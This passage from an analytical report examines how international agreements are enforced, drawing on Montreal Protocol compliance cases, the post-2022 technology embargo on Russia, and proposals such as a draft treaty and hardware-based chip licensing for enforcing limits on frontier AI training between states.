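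In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might miss their obligations. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports, arguing that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control. The committee treated the warning as a formal report of non-compliance, although Russia had not labelled it one, and proposed a mix of aid and trade limits.

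Members adopted the plan that December. In UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, they allowed Russia to export the controlled chemicals to industrialised members within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and told it to prevent their resale elsewhere. They also recommended international aid, with payments to stop if Russia left the committee's questions unsettled. The decision did not explicitly prohibit other exports, and Werksman doubts whether it imposed a ban. Russia nonetheless began to restrict sales to developing countries.

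Developing countries had pushed for tougher limits, and Werksman notes that they competed with Russia in a potentially lucrative market. Because they stood to gain from the penalty, they had no temptation to free ride. This helps explain why the members could agree on trade limits so quickly, but it also gave Russia some grounds to suspect their motives.

Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, under the treaty's practice, one objector did not prevent a consensus. The members had overruled a lone objector only once before, over a technical point raised by Japan. In the Security Council, Russia could have vetoed the same measure.

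Russia could also have left the treaty after giving notice. Werksman thinks it stayed because it would have faced the trade ban as an outsider and because it depended on the goodwill of the industrialised countries.

Aid had more effect than the export limits. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, released its aid in instalments. The first was a grant of $8.6 million to replace CFCs in spray cans, and the second depended on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions. UNEP records that Russia's CFC consumption, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone, fell 41 percent, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, while Russia was formally in breach. Donors later paid Russian producers to shut down. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reported that this would remove half of the world's remaining capacity to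 make CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers).

Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, taking roughly the five extra years it had asked for. The members never formally granted the extension, which kept other countries from claiming the same one. In the meantime, smuggling flourished. By one estimate Werksman cites, illegal shipments from Russia and Estonia into the European Union in 1994 matched the amount the EU allowed its own factories to make.

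### A banned gas reappears

Russia had announced its breach in advance, but the next large breach was secret. Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, and the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should then have fallen slightly faster each year as less of it leaked from old foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed. They calculated that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002 to 2012, a rise of 25 percent, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

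In autumn, air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii carried extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which suggested where the CFC-11 was coming from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then traced its source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan and computer models of how air moves. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase anywhere else they had data, but many regions have no suitable stations, and nobody has traced the remainder.

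Between the two studies, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, got 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces to confirm that they used CFC-11 in foam. One factory kept a stock of the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, "just for show" when inspectors came, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. CFC-11 was about $150 a tonne cheaper and made better foam. EIA blamed lax enforcement and a shortage of HCFC-141b, and estimated that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms might have switched to CFC-11, as Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018) reported. HCFC-141b also harms the ozone layer, though less, and the treaty was phasing it out, which may have made illegal use of CFC-11 more profitable.

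### China cracks down

Before 2018, Chinese enforcement stopped very little illegal CFC-11 production. A ministry spokesman said that officials dealt with 14 cases from 2010 to 2018 and destroyed about 84 tonnes of the gas, according to the trade publication Cooling Post. Scientists later estimated unreported production worldwide at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

China's enforcement effort grew quickly after the discovery. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives the government's own account. Officials demolished two hidden factories in July 2018, one behind a seafood workshop, and found a third in May 2019. They inspected 1,172 firms in autumn 2018 and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors on site every day at all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.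 Legitimate manufacturers set up a reward fund for informers.

Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the level of 2008 to 2012. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fall to enforcement in China and elsewhere. It came too early for the pandemic to explain it. Eastern China accounted for about 60 ± 30 percent of the drop.

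Emissions from eastern China of two gases associated with CFC-11 production began to decline a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that illegal production was already falling in 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may predate the first publication in May 2018, and a wider Chinese campaign against air pollution could have closed some of the plants. The raids can't explain much on their own, since they found tiny amounts compared with the estimated production. Daily supervision of the raw material, and fear of inspection among firms that weren't raided, seem more likely to have mattered.

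Enforcement could not recover the gas already in the walls of buildings. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the new foam holds between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades. They expect limited damage to the ozone layer if production stays low.

### The members' response

No country imposed sanctions on China. In 2018 the members asked the secretariat to review the illegal production in consultation with the fund for developing countries, which had paid many Chinese companies to give up CFCs. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, this request made financial penalties possible, but none followed.

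At the 2019 meeting, Japan said the emissions had brought the treaty's credibility into question, and delegates disagreed over whether accusing particular countries was constructive, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019). The resulting text, UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, names no country. In it, the delegates asked any member that learns it has exceeded its limits to explain how, and asked scientists to find gaps in the monitoring network. At the same meeting, they confirmed China as a member of the compliance committee for two years.

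China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, as HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reported. Because nobody had formally accused the government, it could act without admitting fault. It also lost little by treating the producers as criminals under its own law.

The possibility of sanctions may have mattered even though none were imposed. Chinese officials knew that the members could withhold aid or suspend trading rights, and that in 1995 they had overridden Russia. But Russia was poor and wanted help, whereas China described itself in its 2019 report as the largest producer and exporter of ozone-depleting chemicals. Restricting its exports would have hurt its customers, many of whom would probably have objected. Nobody knows whether the members would have carried out such a threat.

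### How far the case carries over

Outside detection, a government willing to act and an affordable legal alternative seem enough to explain why illegal CFC-11 production in China fell. Chinese authorities had missed nearly all of it, but scientists abroad could detect it without visiting a factory because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and drifts across borders. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the radioactive debris from a test, but by the time it arrives, the step other states most wanted to prevent has already happened.

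The small gain from cheating matters at least as much. At $150 a tonne, unreported production would have saved the whole foam industry about $15 million a year by the highest estimate of its volume, and less than $4 million by the lowest. A government would have little reason to defy its trading partners for that amount. By comparison, Iran gave up several times as much in oil income every day to keep its nuclear programme.

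Individual firms had different incentives. In China's first criminal case, a company had used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years, saving about $127,500 at the same price difference. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* reports that the authorities took about $300,000 in fines and confiscated profits and jailed one employee for ten months. Ignoring the prison term, a firm could expect to profit if it put its chance of being caught below about 42 percent. Until 2018 the actual chance must have been far lower.

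Monitors also had few places to watch, because the thousands of firms that could use CFC-11 all depended on a raw material from 16 known plants. Similarly, in the 1990s donors could eliminate half of the world's remaining production capacity by paying one country's producers to close. Neither shortcut would be available for a norm on a technology that many firms can make from ordinary supplies.

Good measurements also don't guarantee agreement. Scientists have since found that emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas the treaty now also covers, exceed what members report. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) describes the discussions of that gap as among the most heated at the meeting that took it up.

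## Case history of the technology embargo on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, breaking the ban on taking territory by force. That ban is not a rule about technology, but the governments that punished Russia relied heavily on withholding technology, and trade records show in unusual detail how this affected a large economy. The case differs from the ozone treaty, which almost every country had joined and where cheating earned firms little. Russia sought a much larger gain, and several of its biggest trading partners took no part in punishing it.

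### The threat before the invasion

In December 2021, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, President Biden warned Putin of strong economic measures, and the G7 foreign ministers promised "massive consequences" for an attack. They kept the details vague, partly because they hadn't agreed on them. Germany hesitated for weeks to say it would give up Nord Stream 2, a finished but unopened gas pipeline from Russia. In January Biden said that a "minor incursion" might leave the allies arguing over what to do.

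In February President Zelensky asked why the allies would not impose sanctions before the attack. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken answered that sanctions were meant to deter, and that imposing them would remove the threat. The invasion began four days later, and Biden said nobody had expected sanctions to prevent it.

Russia had good reason to expect a mild response. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) describes the first sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 as quite limited. Western governments went further after Russian forces shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, mainly by denying long-term finance to large state-owned companies and banks. They also banned sales of oil-drilling technology but exempted existing contracts, so equipment kept arriving. The sanctions then changed little for years, and Russia kept Crimea.

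Crozet and Hinz, whose work Korhonen and Simola review, estimate that by the end of 2015 the dispute had cost Russia $54 billion in exports and the sanctioning countries $42 billion, with the EU bearing more than 90 percent of the sanctioning countries' losses. European companies nonetheless signed up to Nord Stream 2 in 2015, and by 2021 Russia supplied more than 40 percent of the EU's imported gas.

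Russia used those years to build a domestic payment-card system and move much of its central bank's reserves out of dollars. It also seems to have stocked up on chips. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Dutch exports to Russia of the most sensitive types rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Korhonen and Simola find a similar rise in battlefield goods over the year before the invasion, though they note that recovery from the pandemic may explain some of it.

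Russia had not prepared for the freezing of about $300 billion of its reserves. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody had predicted it. If so, the coalition's heaviest financial sanction could not have deterred the invasion, because Moscow did not expect it. But a clearer threat might have failed too. Putin apparently expected to take Kyiv within days, and he may also have expected Russia's customers to come back, as they had after 2014. There is too little evidence from the Kremlin to say which misjudgement mattered most.

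### Who joined, and what they withheld

The United States formed a coalition with 37 allies and partners, according to Silverado's *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions* (2023). The Global Export Control Coalition, which coordinates the technology controls, has 39 members according to *Exporting Commercial Goods*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls. Its members include the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China, India, Turkey, the Gulf states and the Central Asian republics did not join.

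To avoid the gaps that separate lists could leave, the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain agreed on a shared list of priority goods, which they updated at a meeting in Washington in September 2023. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies 50 types of goods by customs code, so that officials in any country can check a shipment against it. The top tier consists of integrated circuits that are used in precision-guided weapons and that few countries can make. Lower tiers include ball bearings, telescopic sights and computer-controlled machine tools, some of which many countries make.

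A chip from a factory in Taiwan or Malaysia may never pass through a coalition port. To cover such chips, the United States applied its foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Countries that adopted comparable controls on Russia were exempt from the rule, much as members of a climate club are exempt from its tariff. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries but was added after it tightened its own controls in March 2022. The United States later used the same rule to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

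### What Russia lost

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after the invasion, so researchers add up what other countries report selling to it. Korhonen and Simola did this for 772 types of machinery and electronics, of which the EU had restricted 443. They compared restricted with unrestricted goods before and after the invasion, which helps to separate the effect of the controls from the general slump in trade.

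| Average monthly exports of restricted technology goods to Russia | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 sanctioning countries | $2.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 14 other countries | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Both groups | $4.8 billion | $3.5 billion |

Exporters in the coalition largely complied with the embargo. Their sales of restricted goods to Russia fell about 80 percent more than their sales of other technology, and for priority battlefield goods the difference was about 98 percent. Countries outside the coalition replaced roughly two fifths of the lost sales, leaving total sales 27 percent lower.

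Their sales of battlefield goods also seem to have risen, by about 110 percent more than their sales of unrestricted goods. The estimate held when Korhonen and Simola left out China and Hong Kong, so China was not the only source of new supply. But the increase disappeared under a statistical method that gives more weight to large trade flows, probably because many of the increases were in flows that had been small before the war.

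Estimates of the overall fall in Russia's imports of priority goods differ widely. KSE Institute (2024), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of them in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions. The institute's 2026 trackers show a fall of more than half. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the data sources. For the trackers, Risinger and colleagues rely on what exporting countries report, which they say almost certainly misses some trade because countries under Western pressure have a motive to hide it. The later figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the fall.

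### China, Hong Kong and the back roads

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) estimates that China supplied 25 to 30 percent of Russia's priority goods before the war and supplies 75 to 85 percent now. By 2023 China had replaced almost all the coalition's sales of static converters, which power electronic equipment, but it could not do the same for processors. Hong Kong took over that trade, and because it mostly re-exports chips, many of them are probably Western chips resold at a markup. Its monthly sales of the most sensitive chips are still far below what the Netherlands alone used to sell.

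Russia found bearings and optical parts more easily, in Malaysia, Thailand and Kazakhstan, and its total imports of them have probably not fallen much. Trade through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates is harder to trace, because both countries import large amounts of the same goods for their own use. KSE researchers estimated the Emirates' share of Russia's priority imports at about 5 percent in 2023.

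Some European goods reached Russia through its neighbors. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, describe two methods. Traders could resell goods through Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, or send a shipment toward one of these countries by way of Russia, where it disappeared. In the second case, European records show an export but the destination's records show no import. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where the work began, described the scale as limited (Usov, in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*). Risinger and Hilgenstock also find little large-scale diversion through Central Asia, apart from network equipment sent to Kazakhstan.

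The exporters that depended most on Russian customers were in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden, whose governments are among Ukraine's firmest supporters. Risinger and colleagues found that these countries were generally the slowest to cut off sales to Russia and the most likely to redirect them to other members of its customs union. The researchers caution that the redirected amounts are sometimes too small to prove evasion.

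### Higher prices and worse choices

By 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300 percent for priority goods, or about four times what China's other customers paid. It had paid extra even in 2021, perhaps because it bought in small quantities or chose better models. The premium doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales rose sharply, and it kept growing as Russia became more dependent on China. Compared with world prices, however, Russia's premium across all its suppliers stayed below 50 percent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on how one averages across very different goods.

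Machine tools are the one group of priority goods that Russia has imported more of since the controls began. Before the war it bought most of them from coalition countries, which include the world's leading makers. Now it has almost no alternative to Chinese machines, and the premium for them also settled near 300 percent in 2025. At such prices, higher spending doesn't necessarily buy more machines. Trade figures can't show whether the Chinese machines are as precise or last as long as the ones they replace.

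Russia replaced almost all of its lost oil customers. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reports that in the year after the EU embargo and the G7 price cap, seaborne crude exports to coalition countries fell by about 91 percent while the total volume hardly changed. India and China bought most of the rest. The same source puts the share of blocked trade that a target can't redirect at 5 to 10 percent for crude oil, and assumes 50 to 80 percent for specialised machinery. The machinery range is a guess, but it is consistent with Korhonen and Simola's table, in which about 60 percent of the technology trade that Russia lost with the coalition had not been replaced from elsewhere by 2023.

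Technology was the better target because fewer countries make it and one model often can't replace another. Russia still got enough of it to keep building weapons, and Ukrainian officials regularly find Western components in them.

### Threatening the banks

In December 2023 Biden signed an order authorising secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Similar sanctions had cut Iran's oil sales. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse payments, and China's exports to Russia fell by around 15 percent in the spring of 2024 compared with a year earlier.

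The clearest case is India, which in 2023 sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one group of electronic parts. By June 2024 monthly sales had reached $69 million. In July the American deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat. Sales still rose to $137 million in August, second only to China's, then dropped to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat, and to a lesser extent to efforts by both governments to balance their trade. Similar warnings to Central Asian states changed behavior there.

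Chinese suppliers were harder to deter. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the Chinese premium did not jump immediately after the order, as it probably would have if sellers had started charging for a new risk. The United States also had reason to hold back, because cutting off a large Chinese bank would have disrupted its own trade. In August 2025 the Trump administration put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil, but imposed no such tariff on China, which bought at least as much. It dropped the Indian tariff in a trade deal six months later.

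Secondary sanctions also harm allies. Sabatini and Isard report that American secondary sanctions have kept Western companies out of some countries, where Russian, Chinese and Iranian investors then acquired the assets. European governments have long objected to American penalties on European firms. But the United States stopped updating its sanctions on Russia's third-party suppliers after January 2025, and the EU adopted secondary sanctions. The EU's July 2026 package added 51 organisations to its list of military suppliers and sanctions evaders, 27 of them in third countries, and also covered foreign banks, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *21st EU Sanctions Package* (2026).

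### One package at a time

The coalition tightened its sanctions in steps. The EU agreed on an oil embargo in June 2022, but it took effect only in December, which gave Russia six months to find buyers and tankers. The United States did not fully sanction Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, until October 2025.

A small example shows how delay weakens sanctions. Suppose four measures would each do 10 units of harm in their first year, and the target's adaptation halves that harm every year after. If the senders impose all four at once, the harm is 40 units in the first year, then 20, 10 and 5. If they impose one a year, it is 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and it never exceeds 20 however many they add. A government that would give in only at 30 units would therefore give in if the measures came all at once, but not if they came one a year.

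By the fourth year, the gradual policy does nearly four times as much harm as the sudden one, which suits a long war. It also lets the senders threaten further sanctions, and it may be the only policy they can agree on. The need for agreement was probably the main reason for the gradual approach to Russia. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments, and each new package gave members that did business with Russia another chance to protect that business.

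The late measures did have an effect. In the month after the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's oil revenue fell by $1.9 billion to $11.0 billion, the lowest of the war until then (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Oil Tracker*). By July 2026, revenue had risen to $13.8 billion as war in the Gulf squeezed supplies, even though Ukrainian attacks on refineries had cut Russia's fuel exports to a record low (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Oil Tracker*).

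### Each member's exception

Energy divided the coalition from the start. Hungary and Slovakia kept buying Russian oil by pipeline under an exemption from the EU embargo, and Japan kept buying from a project on Sakhalin island. The price cap of December 2022 let Western companies ship and insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less, because the United States wanted to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market. The EU and Britain lowered the cap in 2025, but the United States did not.

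In July 2026 the foreign ministers of several EU countries said that the economic interests of individual members were the main obstacle to the 21st sanctions package, according to Radio Svoboda's *У Євросоюзі погодили 21-й пакет санкцій проти Росії* (2026). The EU adopted the package ten days later with a concession to Greece, one of the world's largest operators of gas tankers. EU companies can continue transferring Russian liquefied gas to ships bound for other countries, which a ban would have stopped from January 2027. The exemption lasts a year but renews automatically, according to the *Sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

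The United States made the largest exception. On 18 September 2026 President Trump signed a law that authorises tariffs of up to 100 percent on the biggest buyers of Russian oil and gas, and sanctions on anyone who sells Russia priority goods or machine tools. The law also lets the president waive many of its penalties. Three weeks later, with diesel at $6.23 a gallon in the United States and midterm elections approaching, Trump announced that Russia would supply millions of tonnes of diesel, and the Treasury licensed the trade until 7 April 2027. In Mint's *Trump-Putin diesel deal* (2026), Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a think tank, asks whether America can impose tariffs on itself.

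The American waiver illustrates Drezner's argument that coalitions fail because members back out rather than because of smuggling. Trump's war with Iran had helped raise fuel prices, and Russia was one of the few countries able to bring them down. A European diplomat told the Kyiv Independent (*Trump allows Russia to supply millions of tons of diesel to US*) that the deal was "very unlikely" to affect prices much but that its symbolism would matter.

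### Belarus plays one sender against another

The coalition extended its export controls to Belarus after Belarus let Russian troops attack Kyiv from its territory. Belarus was already under sanctions for the crackdown that followed its disputed 2020 election. In 2025 the Trump administration began easing sanctions on Belarus in exchange for the release of prisoners.

| Date | American relief | Prisoners freed |
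|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Potash production | 123 |
| March 2026 | Two banks and the finance ministry | 250 |
| September 2026 | Two manufacturers | 25 |

These figures come from Steptoe and do not include every release. *The US–Belarus–Canada Potash Triangle and What It Means for Europe* (Paine, 2026) puts the total over the past year at 700 to 800. Sanctions relief has therefore helped free prisoners. But Belarusian opposition figures warned in June that President Lukashenko was arresting dissidents again, and at least 900 political prisoners remain in jail. If a government gets some relief for each prisoner it releases, it has a reason to take more.

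The United States had its own interest in potash, a fertilizer ingredient. It imports most of its supply from Canada, with which it was in a trade war, and Belarus used to produce about a fifth of the world's potash. The EU did not match the US sanctions relief. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, saw no reason to soften the stance on Belarus because it "is not changing its behaviour", according to Cyprus Mail's *Not the time to soften stance over Belarus, Lithuania says* (2026).

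The EU's refusal made the American relief much less valuable to Belarus. About 90 percent of Belarus's potash exports once passed through the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda, but EU sanctions still block that route, so the potash has to leave through Russia at greater expense. American officials pressed Lithuania for more than a year to reopen the route, and a source told Politico that Lithuania had clearly refused (UNN's *Trump pressures Lithuania to open its ports for Belarusian potash exports*). The relief was partly meant to draw Belarus away from Moscow, but while Klaipėda stays closed to its potash, Belarus depends on Russian railways and ports for its main export.

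Lukashenko has waited out isolation before. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Belarus tests a new path back to the West*, he had shaken off the consequences of his 2006 election by 2008, and those of a 2010 crackdown by 2015. One sanctioning party is now offering him relief, and another's sanctions come up for renewal in February 2027, when a single government could block renewal by refusing its consent.

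In September 2026, France and Slovakia held up the renewal of the EU's Russia sanctions to get the billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the list, reportedly as part of a deal to free a French-British businessman from prison in Azerbaijan. They had leverage because renewal requires a unanimous vote, and without one, sanctions on about 3,000 people and organisations would have lapsed. Steptoe notes that Russia could offer similar deals to individual members at every renewal.

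### The coalition in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the two largest senders of sanctions, the United States and the EU, were moving in opposite directions. On the Monday after Trump's diesel announcement, EU ministers sanctioned almost 1,600 more people and organisations, a record number, bringing the total to nearly 4,600. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, presented the decision partly as a response to the deal, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *EU verhängt Rekord-Sanktionen gegen russische Kriegshelfer*. Kallas also said that sanctions had denied Russia a trillion euros, though the EU has a strong incentive to give a high estimate.

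On 23 November the European Commission proposed a 22nd package. It would ban dealings with about 60 more Russian banks, stop European companies from repairing Russian refineries, and act against third countries that help with evasion, as Interfax-Ukraine's *EU unveils 22nd sanctions package against Russia* reported. The export controls on priority goods have survived better than the energy measures. Direct sales of these goods from coalition countries remain close to zero, probably because Russia never bought more than a tiny share of the coalition's exports of them. Russian oil and gas, by contrast, affect every member's fuel prices.

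More than four and a half years of sanctions had not ended the war. American and European officials were discussing a peace process but had not agreed on when to lift sanctions. The EU wanted to keep them until the war was over, although the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had accepted that relief might come gradually. The EU was also working on a snapback that would restore sanctions if Russia broke a settlement (UA.News' *UE przygotowuje się do szybkiego przywrócenia sankcji wobec Rosji*, citing Politico). Like the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, it could get round a veto, but it would not bind the United States.

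## Proposals for enforcing an AI agreement between states

The embargo on Russia punished it for breaking a rule that nearly every state accepts. No such rule exists for frontier AI, the most capable AI models at any given time. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits what the two leading states, the United States and China, may build. Their presidents declared in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement has no means of enforcement and does not limit the models themselves. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in the same year, but it concerns human rights rather than the power of AI models, and China did not help negotiate it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts towards an agreement on limits as still in very early stages.

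No state has faced sanctions for breaking an agreed limit on frontier AI, so the evidence consists of proposals and analysis. Most of the people who wrote them believe advanced AI could cause human extinction. A government that doesn't share that belief will see less to gain from an agreement and more to gain from breaking it.

### A ceiling on training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to control artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at every kind of mental work. They want a coalition led by the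 United States and China to stop anyone from building it until somebody knows how to control it, which could take decades.

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. The ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about three times as many operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would also restrict research into better training methods and AI chips.

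Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to declared sites, where inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor their use. Companies could keep running existing models there. A hidden cluster just under that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

### From a complaint to an air strike

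Under Article XI of the draft, any member could accuse another of a breach. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The complaint could then go to an Executive Council, which would at first have only two members, the United States and China. The Council could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

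Article XII defines those actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on the hardware. Outside emergencies, states should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that used force would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort, but they include it because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one.

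The sanctions are the vaguest part of this ladder. The Council can only call for them, and the draft doesn't specify which trade members must cut or for how long. By contrast, Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to stop trading listed goods with non-members. Under the MIRI draft, governments would still have to negotiate sanctions after a breach, as they did over Russia. The draft is firmer on states that never joined, since members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. A member could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling its chips.

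The Council decides by consensus, so if the accused state is the United States or China, it can block the inspection, the finding of a violation and the call for sanctions. However, Article XII allows any member with "credible evidence" to take Protective Actions without a vote. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but a member that had used force could block criticism of itself. In a dispute between the two leading powers, formal sanctions could therefore be blocked from the start, leaving each power to rely on its own trade penalties and then on force.

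A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. It has nearly the same steps from complaint to force, but its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it approves inspections and finds violations by majority vote. Neither the United States nor China could block a case alone, so both would probably find this version harder to sign.

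### Reputation, shared keys and closed markets

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries agree on a computing ceiling like MIRI's, but can't switch off each other's data centres. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties for a breach, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trade with countries without it, which is uncertain. A state that could make everything it needs would lose little by being distrusted.

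Finke also surveys how earlier treaties ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, before it expired. Concern for their reputations did not stop either country. But both could give public reasons for their decisions, which would be harder for a government caught running a secret AI project.

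Other researchers would build the penalty into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that sits in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. If the chips need regularly renewed licences to work, and each bloc of states controls licences for the others, any bloc can shut down much of the others' AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to do this often, but they think the power to do it would let a state that had fallen behind bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. If the processors only report what the chips are doing, states still have to retaliate by other means, most likely by abandoning the agreement themselves.

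Shared keys would let states punish a breach almost immediately, but would also give them a new way to punish a state that had kept the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a quorum of states could set the rules that chips enforce. The size of the quorum matters a great deal. In an invented example, five states hold keys to a sixth state's chips and decide independently whether to use them. After a real breach, each has a 0.6 chance of using its key. In a year without a breach, each has a 0.05 chance of misusing it, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel.

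| Keys needed to stop the chips | Chance that a violator loses its chips | Yearly chance that a compliant state does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 23% |
| Three | 68% | 0.1% |
| Five | 8% | practically zero |

Requiring three of the five key holders to act together keeps most of the threat and removes nearly all the risk to a compliant state. But the risk rises again if three of them are close allies, because they may act as one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also recommends requiring several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment as an enforcement tool.

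The equipment isn't ready either. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, three technical and three based on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). They expect that states could get round the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most methods needed years of research, though inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the security processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

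A third group of plans relies on shutting countries out of a market. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from them. Scher and colleagues would let only members own large numbers of AI chips, and suggest that members could also refuse to rent computing power to outsiders or let them use AI models over the internet.

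These plans resemble the climate club, but they could become attractive with fewer members. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model all countries are alike, so a club becomes attractive only after more than half of the others have joined. Only a few countries make advanced chips, so a small group of suppliers could impose serious losses on almost any other country that stayed out. Exclusion would hurt the suppliers themselves much less.

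### Does a race need much enforcement?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would need little punishment to keep them from racing to superintelligence. They start from race advocates' assumption that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The leading state might also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower. If it kept control, a few people inside the country would hold enormous power, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end its democracy. A well-informed government should therefore prefer that nobody race.

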